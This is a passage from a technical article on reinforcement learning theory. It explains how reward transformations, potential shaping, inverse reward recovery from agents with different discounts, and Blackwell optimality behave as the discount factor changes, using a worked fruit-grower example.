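For environments without randomness, Cao and colleagues offer a test that needs no matrices. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, depending on the action. If the links connect all states, only constant shifts are harmless at every discount. Cao and colleagues derived the test for a different problem, recovering a state-only reward from a single agent, but Rolland and colleagues point out that the underlying condition is the same. In the fruit example, Ripe and Done are linked because both can follow Unripe. Nothing leads to Unripe, so it has no links, which matches the freedom to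 change its rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Scaling creates one more exception. The theorem of Skalse and Abate allows a positive scale factor at each discount, and the factors at γ₁ and γ₂ can differ. Suppose R₂ equals k₁R₁ plus a shaping term for γ₁, and also k₂R₁ plus a shaping term for γ₂. Then (k₂ − k₁)R₁ is the difference of the two shaping terms. If k₁ and k₂ differ, R₁ must be a sum A + B, where A is a shaping term for γ₁ and B is one for γ₂.

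The rewards A + B and A + 2B rank policies the same way at both γ₁ and γ₂. At γ₁, A has no effect on the ordering, so both rewards rank policies as B does. At γ₂, B has no effect, so both rank them as A does.

Working out the terms shows that these sums are exactly the rewards of the form f(s) + E[ψ(s′)], where f and ψ can be any functions of the state. They therefore include every reward that depends only on the current state. The grower's reward is not one of them, because picking and abandoning both lead from Unripe to Done but bring different rewards.

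A designer might pay a robot f(s) for the state it is in, or f(s′) for the state it enters. The return in the first case is

f(s₀) + γ[f(s₁) + γf(s₂) + γ²f(s₃) + …],

and the bracket is the return in the second case. The two returns differ only by the fixed amount f(s₀) and the factor γ, so the two rewards order policies alike at every discount above 0. Yet the difference between the rewards, f(s′) − f(s), is not a constant. It is a shaping term with the discount left out, and its residual, (1 − γ)f(s′), is harmless only because it favours the same states as the reward itself. If the task can end, f must also be zero at terminal states.

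If the environment meets the rank condition and the reward is not a sum of this kind, the only changes that preserve the ordering at two discounts are positive scaling, constant shifts, and successor redistribution.

### Recovering a reward from two agents

The same fact is useful in inverse reinforcement learning. If few reward changes are harmless at two discounts, watching behaviour at both should narrow down the reward. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for entropy-regularised agents, which maximise their expected return plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of their choices at each step. Such an agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Its policy π therefore reveals how much better one action is than another, whereas a conventional optimal agent reveals only which is best.

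One agent is not enough. For any function v on the states there is exactly one reward that explains the policy and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so a single policy determines the reward up to shaping at the agent's own discount. The reward's scale is fixed because λ is known, so the exception for rewards that depend only on the state does not apply here.

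Suppose another agent has the same reward but a different discount. Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both policies if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E[w₂(s′)]

holds for all states and actions only if w₁ or w₂ is constant. It is the intersection equation again, with the signs of the potentials reversed. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an endless process, and exact knowledge of both policies, the transition probabilities, λ and the two discounts. It also covers agents that face different transition probabilities, in which case the average on each side uses that agent's own.

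Rolland and colleagues make the same assumptions and derive the rank condition from the definition. For two agents in the same environment with different known discounts, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked differences have rank |S| − 1. No pair of discounts meets this condition in the original three-state environment, but every pair does after its last row is changed.

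The recovery takes three steps. For each state and action, the log of the ratio of the two policies gives

λ log(π₁/π₂) = E[γ₁v₁(s′) − γ₂v₂(s′)] − v₁(s) + v₂(s).

Subtracting the equation for one action from that for another removes the last two terms, which leaves equations for g = γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ alone. The rank condition guarantees that they determine g up to a constant. Putting g back gives v₁ − v₂, and then v₁ follows from

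v₁ = [g − γ₂(v₁ − v₂)]/(γ₁ − γ₂).

The division in the last step is a practical weakness because it magnifies errors. It multiplies them by about 1.4 with discounts of 0.95 and 0.25, but by 100 with 0.95 and 0.94. Real policies must be estimated from a limited number of actions, so observing two agents with nearly equal discounts reveals little about the reward even when the theorem applies. Cao and colleagues make the related point that the linear system must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the solution.

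Their test used discounts of 0.95 and 0.25 in a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. From the policy at 0.95 alone, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. With both policies, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. The test supplied exact policies, so it does not show how much data a researcher would need. Rolland and colleagues likewise recovered the reward in their 100-square grid from two agents that differed only in their discounts.

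When the agent cannot influence some variable, such as the weather, the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with an economic model of a firm's investment, where productivity varies randomly. With two firms that faced different amounts of volatility, the model's matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. They recovered the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), so extra assumptions about the reward can replace some of the missing evidence.

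The discounts must also be known. In a small test problem with two agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that every pair of discounts it tried was compatible with some reward.

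## Can a reward be rewritten so that another discount gives the same best policy?

A designer who knows the best policy at one discount can rewrite the reward so that the same policy is best at every other discount. To do this, the designer applies potential shaping with the optimal value function V*(s) as the potential. V*(s) is the highest expected return an agent can get from state s at the original discount.

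### Shaping with the optimal values

Let γ₁ be the original discount. Shaping the reward with V* as the potential and averaging over next states gives

A(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ₁V*(s′)] − V*(s).

The expectation is the average return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. If a is optimal, this equals V*(s), so A, the optimal advantage function, is zero. Otherwise A is negative, and its size is the average return lost by taking a.

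Suppose an agent with any other discount γ₂ receives A as its reward. No reward is above zero, so no return can be either, and an agent that always takes an originally optimal action gets a return of exactly zero. Any other action gives an immediate negative reward that later rewards cannot offset. The immediate reward alone therefore identifies the optimal actions, so they are the same at every discount, including zero. At a discount of zero, the return from the start depends only on the first action, so the result needs Skalse and Abate's definition of an optimal policy, which requires an optimal action in every state.

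For the fruit at γ₁ = 0.9, the optimal values are 1.8 in Unripe, 2 in Ripe and 0 in Done. The rewritten reward is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 for waiting, 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for picking the unripe fruit, and −1.8 for abandoning it. It is 0 for every action in Ripe and Done. A grower with a discount of 0.4 picks at once under the original reward but waits under the rewritten one.

### Other forms of the same rewriting

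By the residual identity, part of this shaping term cancels for an agent with discount γ₂, so the designer needs to add only the remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V*(s′)], to the original reward. The agent multiplies future value by γ₂ and the added reward supplies the missing γ₁ − γ₂, so the optimal values at the new discount are again V*. At γ₂ = 0.4, the grower gets an added reward of 0.5 × 2 = 1 for waiting and a discounted 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for then picking the ripe fruit, which adds up to the original 1.8.

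If the original reward depends only on the state, the new one can too. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the formula

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ₂ maxₐ E[V*(s′)].

The new discount must be above zero, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to prefer any action when the reward depends only on the current state. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) uses an equivalent formula for tasks with a time limit. Optimal values in these tasks depend on the time left, so the new reward generally has to change with the time step.

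*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses another form, which amounts to subtracting (1 − γ₁/γ₂)V*(s) from every reward in state s. This never changes which action has the highest immediate reward. The paper proves that any policy that is optimal for some reward at one discount is also optimal for some reward at any higher discount, and concludes that a higher discount makes the set of possible optimal policies larger. But the construction also works for any positive γ₂ below γ₁. For the grower at a discount of 0.4, it adds 2.25 to every reward in Unripe and 2.5 to every reward in Ripe, so waiting is worth 2.25 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 4.05 and picking now is worth 3.25. The set of possible optimal policies is therefore the same at all positive discounts. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at a discount of zero, but this assumes that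 the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If it isn't, using the advantage function as the reward can make any deterministic policy optimal at zero.

Keeping the best policy is a weak requirement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. This reward does not depend on the discount, so it too works at every discount. The advantage function keeps more of the original problem because it also records how much return each mistake lost at γ₁.

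### What the rewriting costs

The designer has to solve the original problem to compute V*, and she could then give the agent the solution directly. The rewritten reward also depends on the environment in which she solved the problem.

Suppose frost now destroys the waiting fruit with probability 3/4. Under the original reward at discount 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × ¼ × 2 = 0.45, so the grower should pick at once. But the table of advantages still gives 0 for waiting and −0.8 for picking, so a grower who follows it waits. The designer can instead compute the shaping term from the state the grower actually reaches, which preserves the best policy in every environment for an agent with discount γ₁. For an agent with another discount, the residual still contains the old optimal values, so the best policy may change if the new environment has changed those values.

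Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when learning rewards from demonstrations. An unrestricted version of their method recovers the advantage function, which they call "entangled" with the environment. In random environments with 16 states, they learned one reward that could depend on the action and another that could depend only on the state, then changed the transition probabilities and trained new agents on each. Agents trained on the action-dependent reward did only marginally better than random, while those trained on the state-only reward were optimal.

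They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. With a state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. These tests changed the environment and kept the discount fixed, but a designer who uses advantages to move a policy to a new discount has the same problem.

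### Agents that choose at random

Entropy-regularised agents allow the same freedom. At any discount γ below 1, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the one reward that explains such an agent's policy π with a chosen value function v:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here λ is the weight the agent puts on randomness. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ), so taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s). Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γE[v(s′)], so r(s, a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)]. This is the only possible reward once π, γ and v are fixed.

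We still need to check that v is the optimal value function of this reward. Let g(s) = (V*(s) − v(s))/λ, where V* is the true optimal value function. Substituting the reward into the equation for V* shows that exp(g(s)) is an average, over the policy's actions, of exp(γE[g(s′)]). This average is at most exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g, which is possible only if max g ≤ 0. Similarly, min g ≥ γ min g, so min g ≥ 0, and therefore g is zero everywhere.

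Suppose λ = 1 and the grower waits with probability 0.6, picks with probability 0.3 and abandons with probability 0.1. If v is zero everywhere, her rewards in Unripe are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. These rewards don't depend on the discount, so they produce her policy at every discount, just as the advantage function does for a conventional agent. If v is 2 in Ripe and 0 elsewhere, the reward for waiting is −2.31 at a discount of 0.9 and −1.31 at 0.4, and each reward function produces the same policy at its own discount.

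Cao and colleagues show that a policy over k actions fixes only k − 1 numbers in each state, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the state's value can still be chosen freely. An observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly but nothing about its rewards therefore has no evidence about its discount.

### Lowering the discount on purpose

An agent with a high discount has to trace the effects of its actions over many steps, which takes a lot of experience. Rewriting the reward would let it learn with a lower discount, but this requires V*, which the agent is trying to find. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) replaces V* with a guess h, called a heuristic, which may come from expert knowledge or earlier data. The agent learns with a discount γ₂ below the true discount γ₁ and receives an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′) on each step. The method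 thus deliberately adds the residual that a mismatched shaping term would leave. During training γ₂ rises towards γ₁, so the guess has less and less influence.

For the grower, with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.4, the modified reward makes waiting worth 0.5h(Ripe) + 0.8 if h is zero in Done. Picking now is worth 1, so she correctly waits whenever h(Ripe) is above 0.4. The true value is 2, so a rough guess is enough. If the ripe fruit were worth only 1, she should pick now, because waiting would be worth 0.9. The modified reward would then make waiting worth 0.5h(Ripe) + 0.4, so she would wrongly wait if the guess were above 1.2, but would still pick now if it were too low.

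Cheng and colleagues split the return that a learned policy loses in the original problem into two parts. Regret is the loss from failing to solve the modified problem, and bias is the loss from solving the modified problem instead of the original one. Bias is zero if h = V*, whatever γ₂ is, and adding a constant to h changes neither part. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding the most favourable constant, the bias is at most

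((1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁))² ε.

With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.94, the bound is 36ε. It is loose, since it still equals ε when the two discounts are the same and the true bias is zero.

A better guarantee holds for cautious guesses. A guess h is improvable if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus γ₁ times the expected h of the next state is at least h. Then h never exceeds the optimal value of the modified problem, and the bias depends only on how far h underestimates V* along the optimal policy's path. Learning methods that deliberately underestimate value where data are scarce can produce such guesses.

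Cheng and colleagues trained simulated robots on five tasks, with 30 final runs per method. In four, they built the heuristic from data collected by partly trained agents. In the fifth, a reaching task, they used the distance to the target. Their method generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, but the gain was minor on one running task, and on a swimming task the method may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount without a heuristic (h = 0) did not help. Ordinary potential shaping with the same heuristic and an unchanged discount did worse than no shaping, which they attribute partly to a change in reward scale. On a hopping task, the best ratio γ₂/γ₁ was about 0.95, and performance dropped when they raised it above 0.98.

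The comparison slightly favours the new method, because two extra settings were tuned for it after the baseline had been tuned. The robots were scored by undiscounted total reward, whereas the theorem concerns return at γ₁. Still, the failure of h = 0 and the drop at high ratios suggest that the gain comes from combining a shorter horizon with a useful heuristic.

Koprulu and colleagues' rising discount schedule uses the same mechanism, since their modified problem differs from this one only by correct shaping at the agent's current discount. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2023) applies the mechanism to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The method uses each trajectory's return as the heuristic and lowers the discount more on trajectories that went well, where the heuristic is more trustworthy. It improved four existing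 algorithms by 9% on average over 27 datasets, and by more than 50% on some datasets where the original algorithm was inconsistent. It only requires relabeling the rewards and discounts in the data.

### Can the whole ranking be carried over?

Rewriting the reward this way keeps the best policy but can reorder the others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) leaves open whether some other transformation could preserve the entire ordering of policies. A small example shows that no transformation can do this in general.

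Suppose the grower takes her fruit to market by one of two roads. The slow road takes two steps and always gets her there. The fast road takes one step and gives her a reward of 1 for choosing it, but half the time she loses the fruit. At the market she can sell the fruit for 10 or give it away for nothing. The table shows her expected returns. The last column uses the advantages from γ₁ = 0.9 as the reward.

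| Plan | Original reward, discount 0.9 | Original reward, discount 0.4 | Rewritten reward, discount 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow road, sell | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fast road, sell | 5.5 | 3 | −2.6 |
| Fast road, give away | 1 | 1 | −4.6 |
| Slow road, give away | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

The rewriting restores the best plan, but the worst plan at 0.9 is now second best.

No other reward gives the original ranking at a discount of 0.4 either. Let d be the difference between the rewards for selling and giving away. Choosing one over the other changes the return by γ²d on the slow road and by γd/2 on the fast road. The original ranking puts both fast plans between the two slow plans, so this change must be larger on the slow road. At 0.4, however, it is 0.16d on the slow road and 0.2d on the fast road.

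The ranking of randomised policies also rules out every other discount. At a discount of 0.9, giving away after the fast road ties with taking the slow road and selling with probability 10/81. Selling after the fast road ties with taking the slow road and selling with probability 55/81. Any reward that preserves both ties must make the difference in value between selling and giving away on the fast road 45/81, or 5/9, of the difference on the slow road. This ratio is 1/(2γ), which equals 5/9 only at γ = 0.9.

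Some rankings do carry over to another discount. The one in the fruit example can be kept at every discount because the grower has only one real decision. For a larger environment, a designer can check a given list of policies with the linear program in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). The program represents each policy by its expected discounted visits to each state, so that its return is a weighted sum of the rewards, and then searches for rewards that put the returns in the required order. By computing the visits at the new discount, the designer can find out whether any reward reproduces the old ranking.

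The obstacle disappears if the reward may depend on the time step. Tessler and Mannor divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount and preserves the ranking of trajectories by total reward. Moving the grower's problem from 0.9 to 0.4 means multiplying the reward at step t by (0.9/0.4)ᵗ. Selling would then pay 22.5 after the fast road and about 50.6 after the slow one, and all four returns would equal their original values. The multiplier grows exponentially and passes 3,000 by the tenth step, so an agent with long episodes would have to learn from enormous late rewards. No multiplier works at a discount of zero, because every reward after the first is multiplied by zero.

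## What happens to reward equivalence as the discount approaches one?

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as the discount rises, so it stays the same above some discount below 1. Under the looser standard of equivalence, which compares only optimal policies, whether two rewards are equivalent therefore also stops changing near 1. How close to 1 the discount must be depends on the rewards, and some reward changes that seem to preserve equivalence in the limit break it at every discount below 1.

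### Why the switching stops

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation gives one linear equation per state, with γ among the coefficients. Solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. For example, waiting and then picking the ripe fruit is worth 2γ, and a policy that earns 1 now and on every second step after that, forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ²).

The difference between the values of two policies is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is zero at every discount, it is zero at only finitely many, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. The order of two policies can change only at one of these zeros. The grower has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies (policies that never randomise), so there are finitely many pairs to compare and a last discount below 1 at which any pair changes order. Above that discount, a policy that is optimal stays optimal as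 the discount approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit Smallwood (1966) with the resulting division of the discounts from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy.

The number of intervals can be large even when there is only one decision. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a walk along a line of states. The walk's return is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards along the line, so a designer can choose rewards that make it cross 1 at any values of γ. Six states are enough to switch the best choice at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. We therefore can't infer the best policy at 0.99 from the best policies at 0.7 and 0.9.

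The argument requires a finite set of candidate policies. Suppose the fruit kept ripening forever and was worth 2 − 1/(n + 1) after n steps, which takes infinitely many states to describe. The grower should wait 6 steps at a discount of 0.99 and 70 steps at 0.9999, and her best waiting time keeps growing as the discount rises. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, point to counterexamples of this kind. They also describe how the argument can fail in finite environments. An agent that dislikes risk may act differently at different time steps, because discounting makes later gambles smaller and less worrying. Its candidate policies are then sequences of decision rules, of which there are infinitely many.

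The stricter standard ranks all policies, including randomised ones, and this ranking may never settle as the discount approaches 1. In the example of the two roads to market, taking the fast road and giving the fruit away is worth 1 at every discount. Taking the slow road and selling with probability p is worth 10γ²p, so the two policies tie at p = 1/(10γ²). This value of p is about 0.123 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.102 at 0.99, and it keeps falling towards 0.1. Every increase in the discount changes the order of some pair of policies, even when the discount is already close to 1.

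### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for every discount sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. If the threshold is known, solving the discounted problem at any discount between it and 1 gives a Blackwell-optimal policy.

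The threshold is easy to confuse with the discount from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik separate the two with a choice between three actions:

| Action | Rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

The second action beats the first between discounts of 1/4 and 1/2. The third has a return of 1 at γ = 3/4 and a lower return at every other discount. The first action is therefore optimal at every discount from 1/2 upwards. The threshold is nevertheless 3/4, because an algorithm that solves the problem at that discount may choose the third action, which is not Blackwell optimal.

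Now suppose an agent can have 1 now or 1 + ε one step later, where ε is a small positive number. Waiting is worth γ(1 + ε), so the best choice switches at

γ = 1/(1 + ε).

Waiting is Blackwell optimal for every positive ε, but an agent with a discount of 0.99 takes the reward now if ε is 0.01 or less. For any discount below 1, a small enough ε makes the agent take the reward now, so no single discount recovers the Blackwell-optimal policies of all rewards.

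Two reward functions can have the same Blackwell-optimal policy but different optimal policies at a particular discount. The reward functions with ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02 have the same Blackwell-optimal policy, but at a discount of 0.985 it is optimal to take the reward now under the first and to wait under the second. At ε = 0, taking the reward now is optimal at every discount below 1. An arbitrarily small error in a reward function can therefore change its Blackwell-optimal policy, which matters if the reward function was learned from data.

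### From gain to bias and beyond

We can split a policy's return into parts that grow or shrink at different speeds as the discount γ approaches 1. The gain g is the policy's long-run average reward per step. A reward of g per step forever contributes g/(1 − γ) to the return, which grows without limit. The bias h is the total by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain before it settles into its long-run pattern. For discounts near 1, the return is approximately g/(1 − γ) + h.

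The full formula is simpler in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. For small ρ,

γV = g/ρ + h + ρh₁ + ρ²h₂ + …

where V is the value of the policy from a given state, and the coefficients g, h, h₁, h₂ and so on do not depend on the discount. Near ρ = 0 each term outweighs all the terms after it. To find which of two policies is better at discounts close to 1, compare their gains. If the gains tie, compare the biases, and if those tie, compare h₁, and so on until some coefficient differs.

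In 1969, Veinott turned this procedure into a sequence of optimality criteria. The first requires the highest gain, the second requires the highest bias among policies with the highest gain, and each later criterion adds one coefficient. In an environment with n states, a policy that meets all the criteria up to the coefficient h₍ₙ₋₂₎ is Blackwell optimal.

Gain alone is often a weak test. If a task ends in a state that gives zero reward forever, every policy that finishes has a gain of zero, and its bias is its total undiscounted reward. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example, adapted from a textbook, in which the total rewards are also equal. Suppose one route gives a reward of 2 immediately and another gives 1 now and 1 a step later. Both have gain 0 and bias 2. The expansions are 2 − 2ρ + … for the first route and 2 − 3ρ + … for the second, so the first is better because its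 h₁ coefficient is larger. With three states, the comparison may have to go as far as h₁, as it does here.

### How close to one is close enough?

For any finite MDP with rational data, Grand-Clément and Petrik used the threshold to reduce finding a Blackwell-optimal policy to solving an ordinary discounted problem. Earlier reductions required extra assumptions about the environment, such as deterministic transitions or a limit on how long the process takes to return to some state.

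A discount factor γ at which two policies have equal value, called a crossing, is a root of a polynomial in γ, and 1 is a root of the same polynomial. If the rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, multiplying through gives a polynomial with integer coefficients. A 1979 theorem by Rump sets a minimum distance between any two distinct roots of such a polynomial, so every crossing below 1 is at least that far below it.

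The guaranteed discount can be extremely close to 1. In the fruit example the true threshold is 0.5, but putting the example's three states and largest reward of 2 into the formula gives a guaranteed discount of about 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 1. A linear-programming method that uses enough digits can still solve the problem in polynomial time, because the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Methods whose number of steps grows like 1/(1 − γ), as the known bound for policy iteration does, may need far too many steps.

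Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, found a much better guarantee. They assume n states, integer rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Their Blackwell threshold, written as an interest rate, satisfies

1/ρ ≤ 4 W M^(n−1) C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down. For the fruit this gives 1/ρ ≤ 48, so any discount above 48/49, or about 0.98, is high enough. Subtracting 1 from every reward halves W without affecting the threshold, since constant shifts are harmless in an endless process, and the guarantee improves to 0.96.

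Part of the improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. A policy is optimal if no change of action in a single state improves it, so Allamigeon and colleagues compare only policies that differ in one state. They write each comparison as a polynomial in ρ. For waiting versus picking now, the polynomial is 1 − ρ, which has a root at ρ = 1, a discount of 0.5. In general, the lowest-order nonzero coefficient is an integer, so its size is at least 1. If no coefficient is larger than H in size, the remaining terms cannot cancel the lowest-order term while ρ is below 1/(2H), so no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H).

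The assumption about integers is necessary. The choice between rewards of 1 and 1 + ε has only three states, but its threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1. Multiplying the rewards by a constant to make them integers doesn't solve this problem, because with ε = 1/1,000 they become 1,000 and 1,001, so W is 1,001.

### Environments with extreme thresholds

The bound on 1/ρ grows exponentially with the number of states. Each additional state multiplies it by roughly 2M, where transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. For rewards between −1 and 1 and M = 2, the bound is about 950,000 with 10 states and 740 billion with 20.

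Some environments have thresholds that are exponentially close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a first state in which the agent can either rest for a reward of 0 or collect a positive reward and risk moving along a chain. At each state of the chain, the agent moves on with probability 1/M and otherwise falls back to the start. The last state gives a reward of −1 per step forever. With 20 states, M = 2 and a reward of 1 for each attempt, the probability that an attempt reaches the last state without falling back is 1/524,288.

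An agent that keeps collecting will eventually reach the last state, so its gain is −1. Resting has a gain of 0 and is Blackwell optimal. Yet an agent with a discount of 0.99999 keeps collecting, because it discounts the distant loss too heavily. Resting becomes the better choice only at a discount of about 0.999998. The corresponding 1/ρ is about 524,000, far below the guarantee of 740 billion. The example matches the guarantee's dependence on M, but nobody knows whether the remaining factor of roughly 2ⁿ is necessary.

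Deterministic environments are easier, though their thresholds can still be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues turn any integer polynomial with a root between 0 and 1 into a loop of states whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients and whose threshold is its largest root below 1. With W fixed, log(1/ρ) grows at least as fast as (n log n)^(1/3) for the best known polynomials, and the best upper bound on its growth is √n log n.

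Lower rungs of the ladder don't need the discount to be as close to one. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz gave the first bounds for rungs above gain in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (2025). They later tightened these bounds with Allamigeon and corrected one of their methods, which had relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition. For a deterministic environment with 20 states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the newer general formulas guarantee the highest gain if 1/ρ exceeds 5,320, the highest bias if it exceeds 23,940, and Blackwell optimality if it exceeds about 1.4 million. The 2025 formula requires about 237,000 for gain alone.

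Dewanto and Gallagher warn that with a discount very near 1, rounding errors can hide the small terms of the expansion. The computed policy may then have the highest gain and bias but fail a stricter optimality criterion. They recommend a discount above the threshold but not too close to 1, which is hard to choose when the threshold is unknown.

### Shaping without the discount

Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, which is potential shaping without the discount, can change the agent's choice no matter how close its discount is to 1.

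By the residual identity, undiscounted shaping adds

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the return of an agent with discount γ. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the second part is a weighted average of the potentials that the agent meets. At a discount of 0.9 the first ten states after the start carry 65% of the weight. At 0.999 they carry 1%. In the limit, any finite stretch at the beginning counts for nothing, and what remains is the long-run average potential under the policy. Dewanto and Gallagher state the same limit for transition matrices: (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of a policy's transition probabilities tends to the long-run share of time it spends in each state.

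Undiscounted shaping leaves the gain unchanged, because its effect on the return stays bounded as γ approaches one, while a change in gain would make the return change without limit. It changes the bias by the policy's long-run average potential minus Φ(s₀). Since Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies from a given start state, the change in bias favors policies that settle among states of high potential.

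Suppose an agent chooses once between two absorbing states, A and B, which it can never leave. Entering A gives a reward of 1, entering B gives 2, and all later rewards are 0. Both choices have a gain of 0, and B is better at every discount because its bias is 2, compared with 1 for A. Suppose A has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. With undiscounted shaping, the reward for entering A becomes 1 + 5 = 6. The reward for staying there is 5 − 5 = 0 on each step, so the agent keeps the bonus. The reward for entering B is still 2. The agent therefore chooses A at every discount, and the Blackwell-optimal policy changes from choosing B to choosing A.

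The correct term gives almost the same rewards but takes the bonus back in instalments:

| Discount | Bonus for entering A | Charge on each later step | Discounted total of the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.999 | 4.995 | 0.005 | 4.995 |
| Undiscounted shaping | 5 | 0 | 0 |

As the discount rises, the per-step penalty shrinks towards zero, but its discounted total approaches 5. Undiscounted shaping has no such penalty. Every row except the last describes a change that is harmless at its own discount, but the limit of these changes is harmful at every discount below 1.

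A similar effect arises when the agent never gets stuck anywhere. A robot moves between rooms A and B. From B it always returns to A, and in A it can choose a move that takes it to B with probability 0.9 or one with probability 0.1. If all rewards are zero, the two policies tie. Now suppose undiscounted shaping is applied with a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B. Both policies still have a gain of 0, but the first spends 9/19 of its time in B and the second 1/11, so shaping raises their biases in A by about 4.7 and 0.9. Only the first policy is now Blackwell optimal, although both have the highest gain and keep returning to both rooms. This contradicts a statement by Dewanto and Gallagher that the highest gain is enough for Blackwell optimality whenever every policy keeps returning to every state.

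### When the potential is zero at the end

If every policy eventually reaches a terminal state with potential zero, the long-run average potential is zero for all of them. Undiscounted shaping then changes every policy's bias from a given start state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so a policy with the highest total reward still has the highest total after shaping. Shaping can still change the ranking of policies tied on total reward, because it also affects the next criterion, which breaks those ties.

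Take the two routes that both pay a total of 2, and give the middle state of the slower one a potential of x. The slower route now pays 1 + x and then 1 − x, so its return is

1 + x + γ(1 − x) = 1 + γ + x(1 − γ).

The direct route still returns 2. Its return minus the slower route's is (1 − γ)(1 − x), so for any x above 1 the slower route is better at every discount below 1. Gain and bias have not changed relative to one another, but the Blackwell-optimal policy has changed.

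These examples follow a general pattern. If the potential is treated as a reward collected in each state the agent occupies, it has its own gain, bias and higher coefficients under each policy. Undiscounted shaping adds the potential's gain to the policy's bias, the potential's bias to the policy's h₁, and so on for the higher coefficients. The policy's bias also changes by −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the policy. In the example of the two routes, the potential's bias is x on the slower route and 0 on the direct one. Shaping therefore raises the slower route's h₁ from −3 to −3 + x, which exceeds the direct route's −2 when x is greater than 1.

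Undiscounted shaping is therefore safe when policies differ in gain, provided the discount is close enough to 1. How close depends on the potential. If one policy's gain is higher by 0.01, its advantage in return is roughly 0.01/(1 − γ), and a potential with a range of 5 can change the comparison by up to 5. The advantage is guaranteed to exceed that change only when the discount is above about 0.998. When policies have equal gain and differ in bias, shaping is safe if the range of the potential is smaller than the gap between the biases. A and B did not meet this condition, because the gap was 1 and the range was 5.

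### Fixed changes that are always safe

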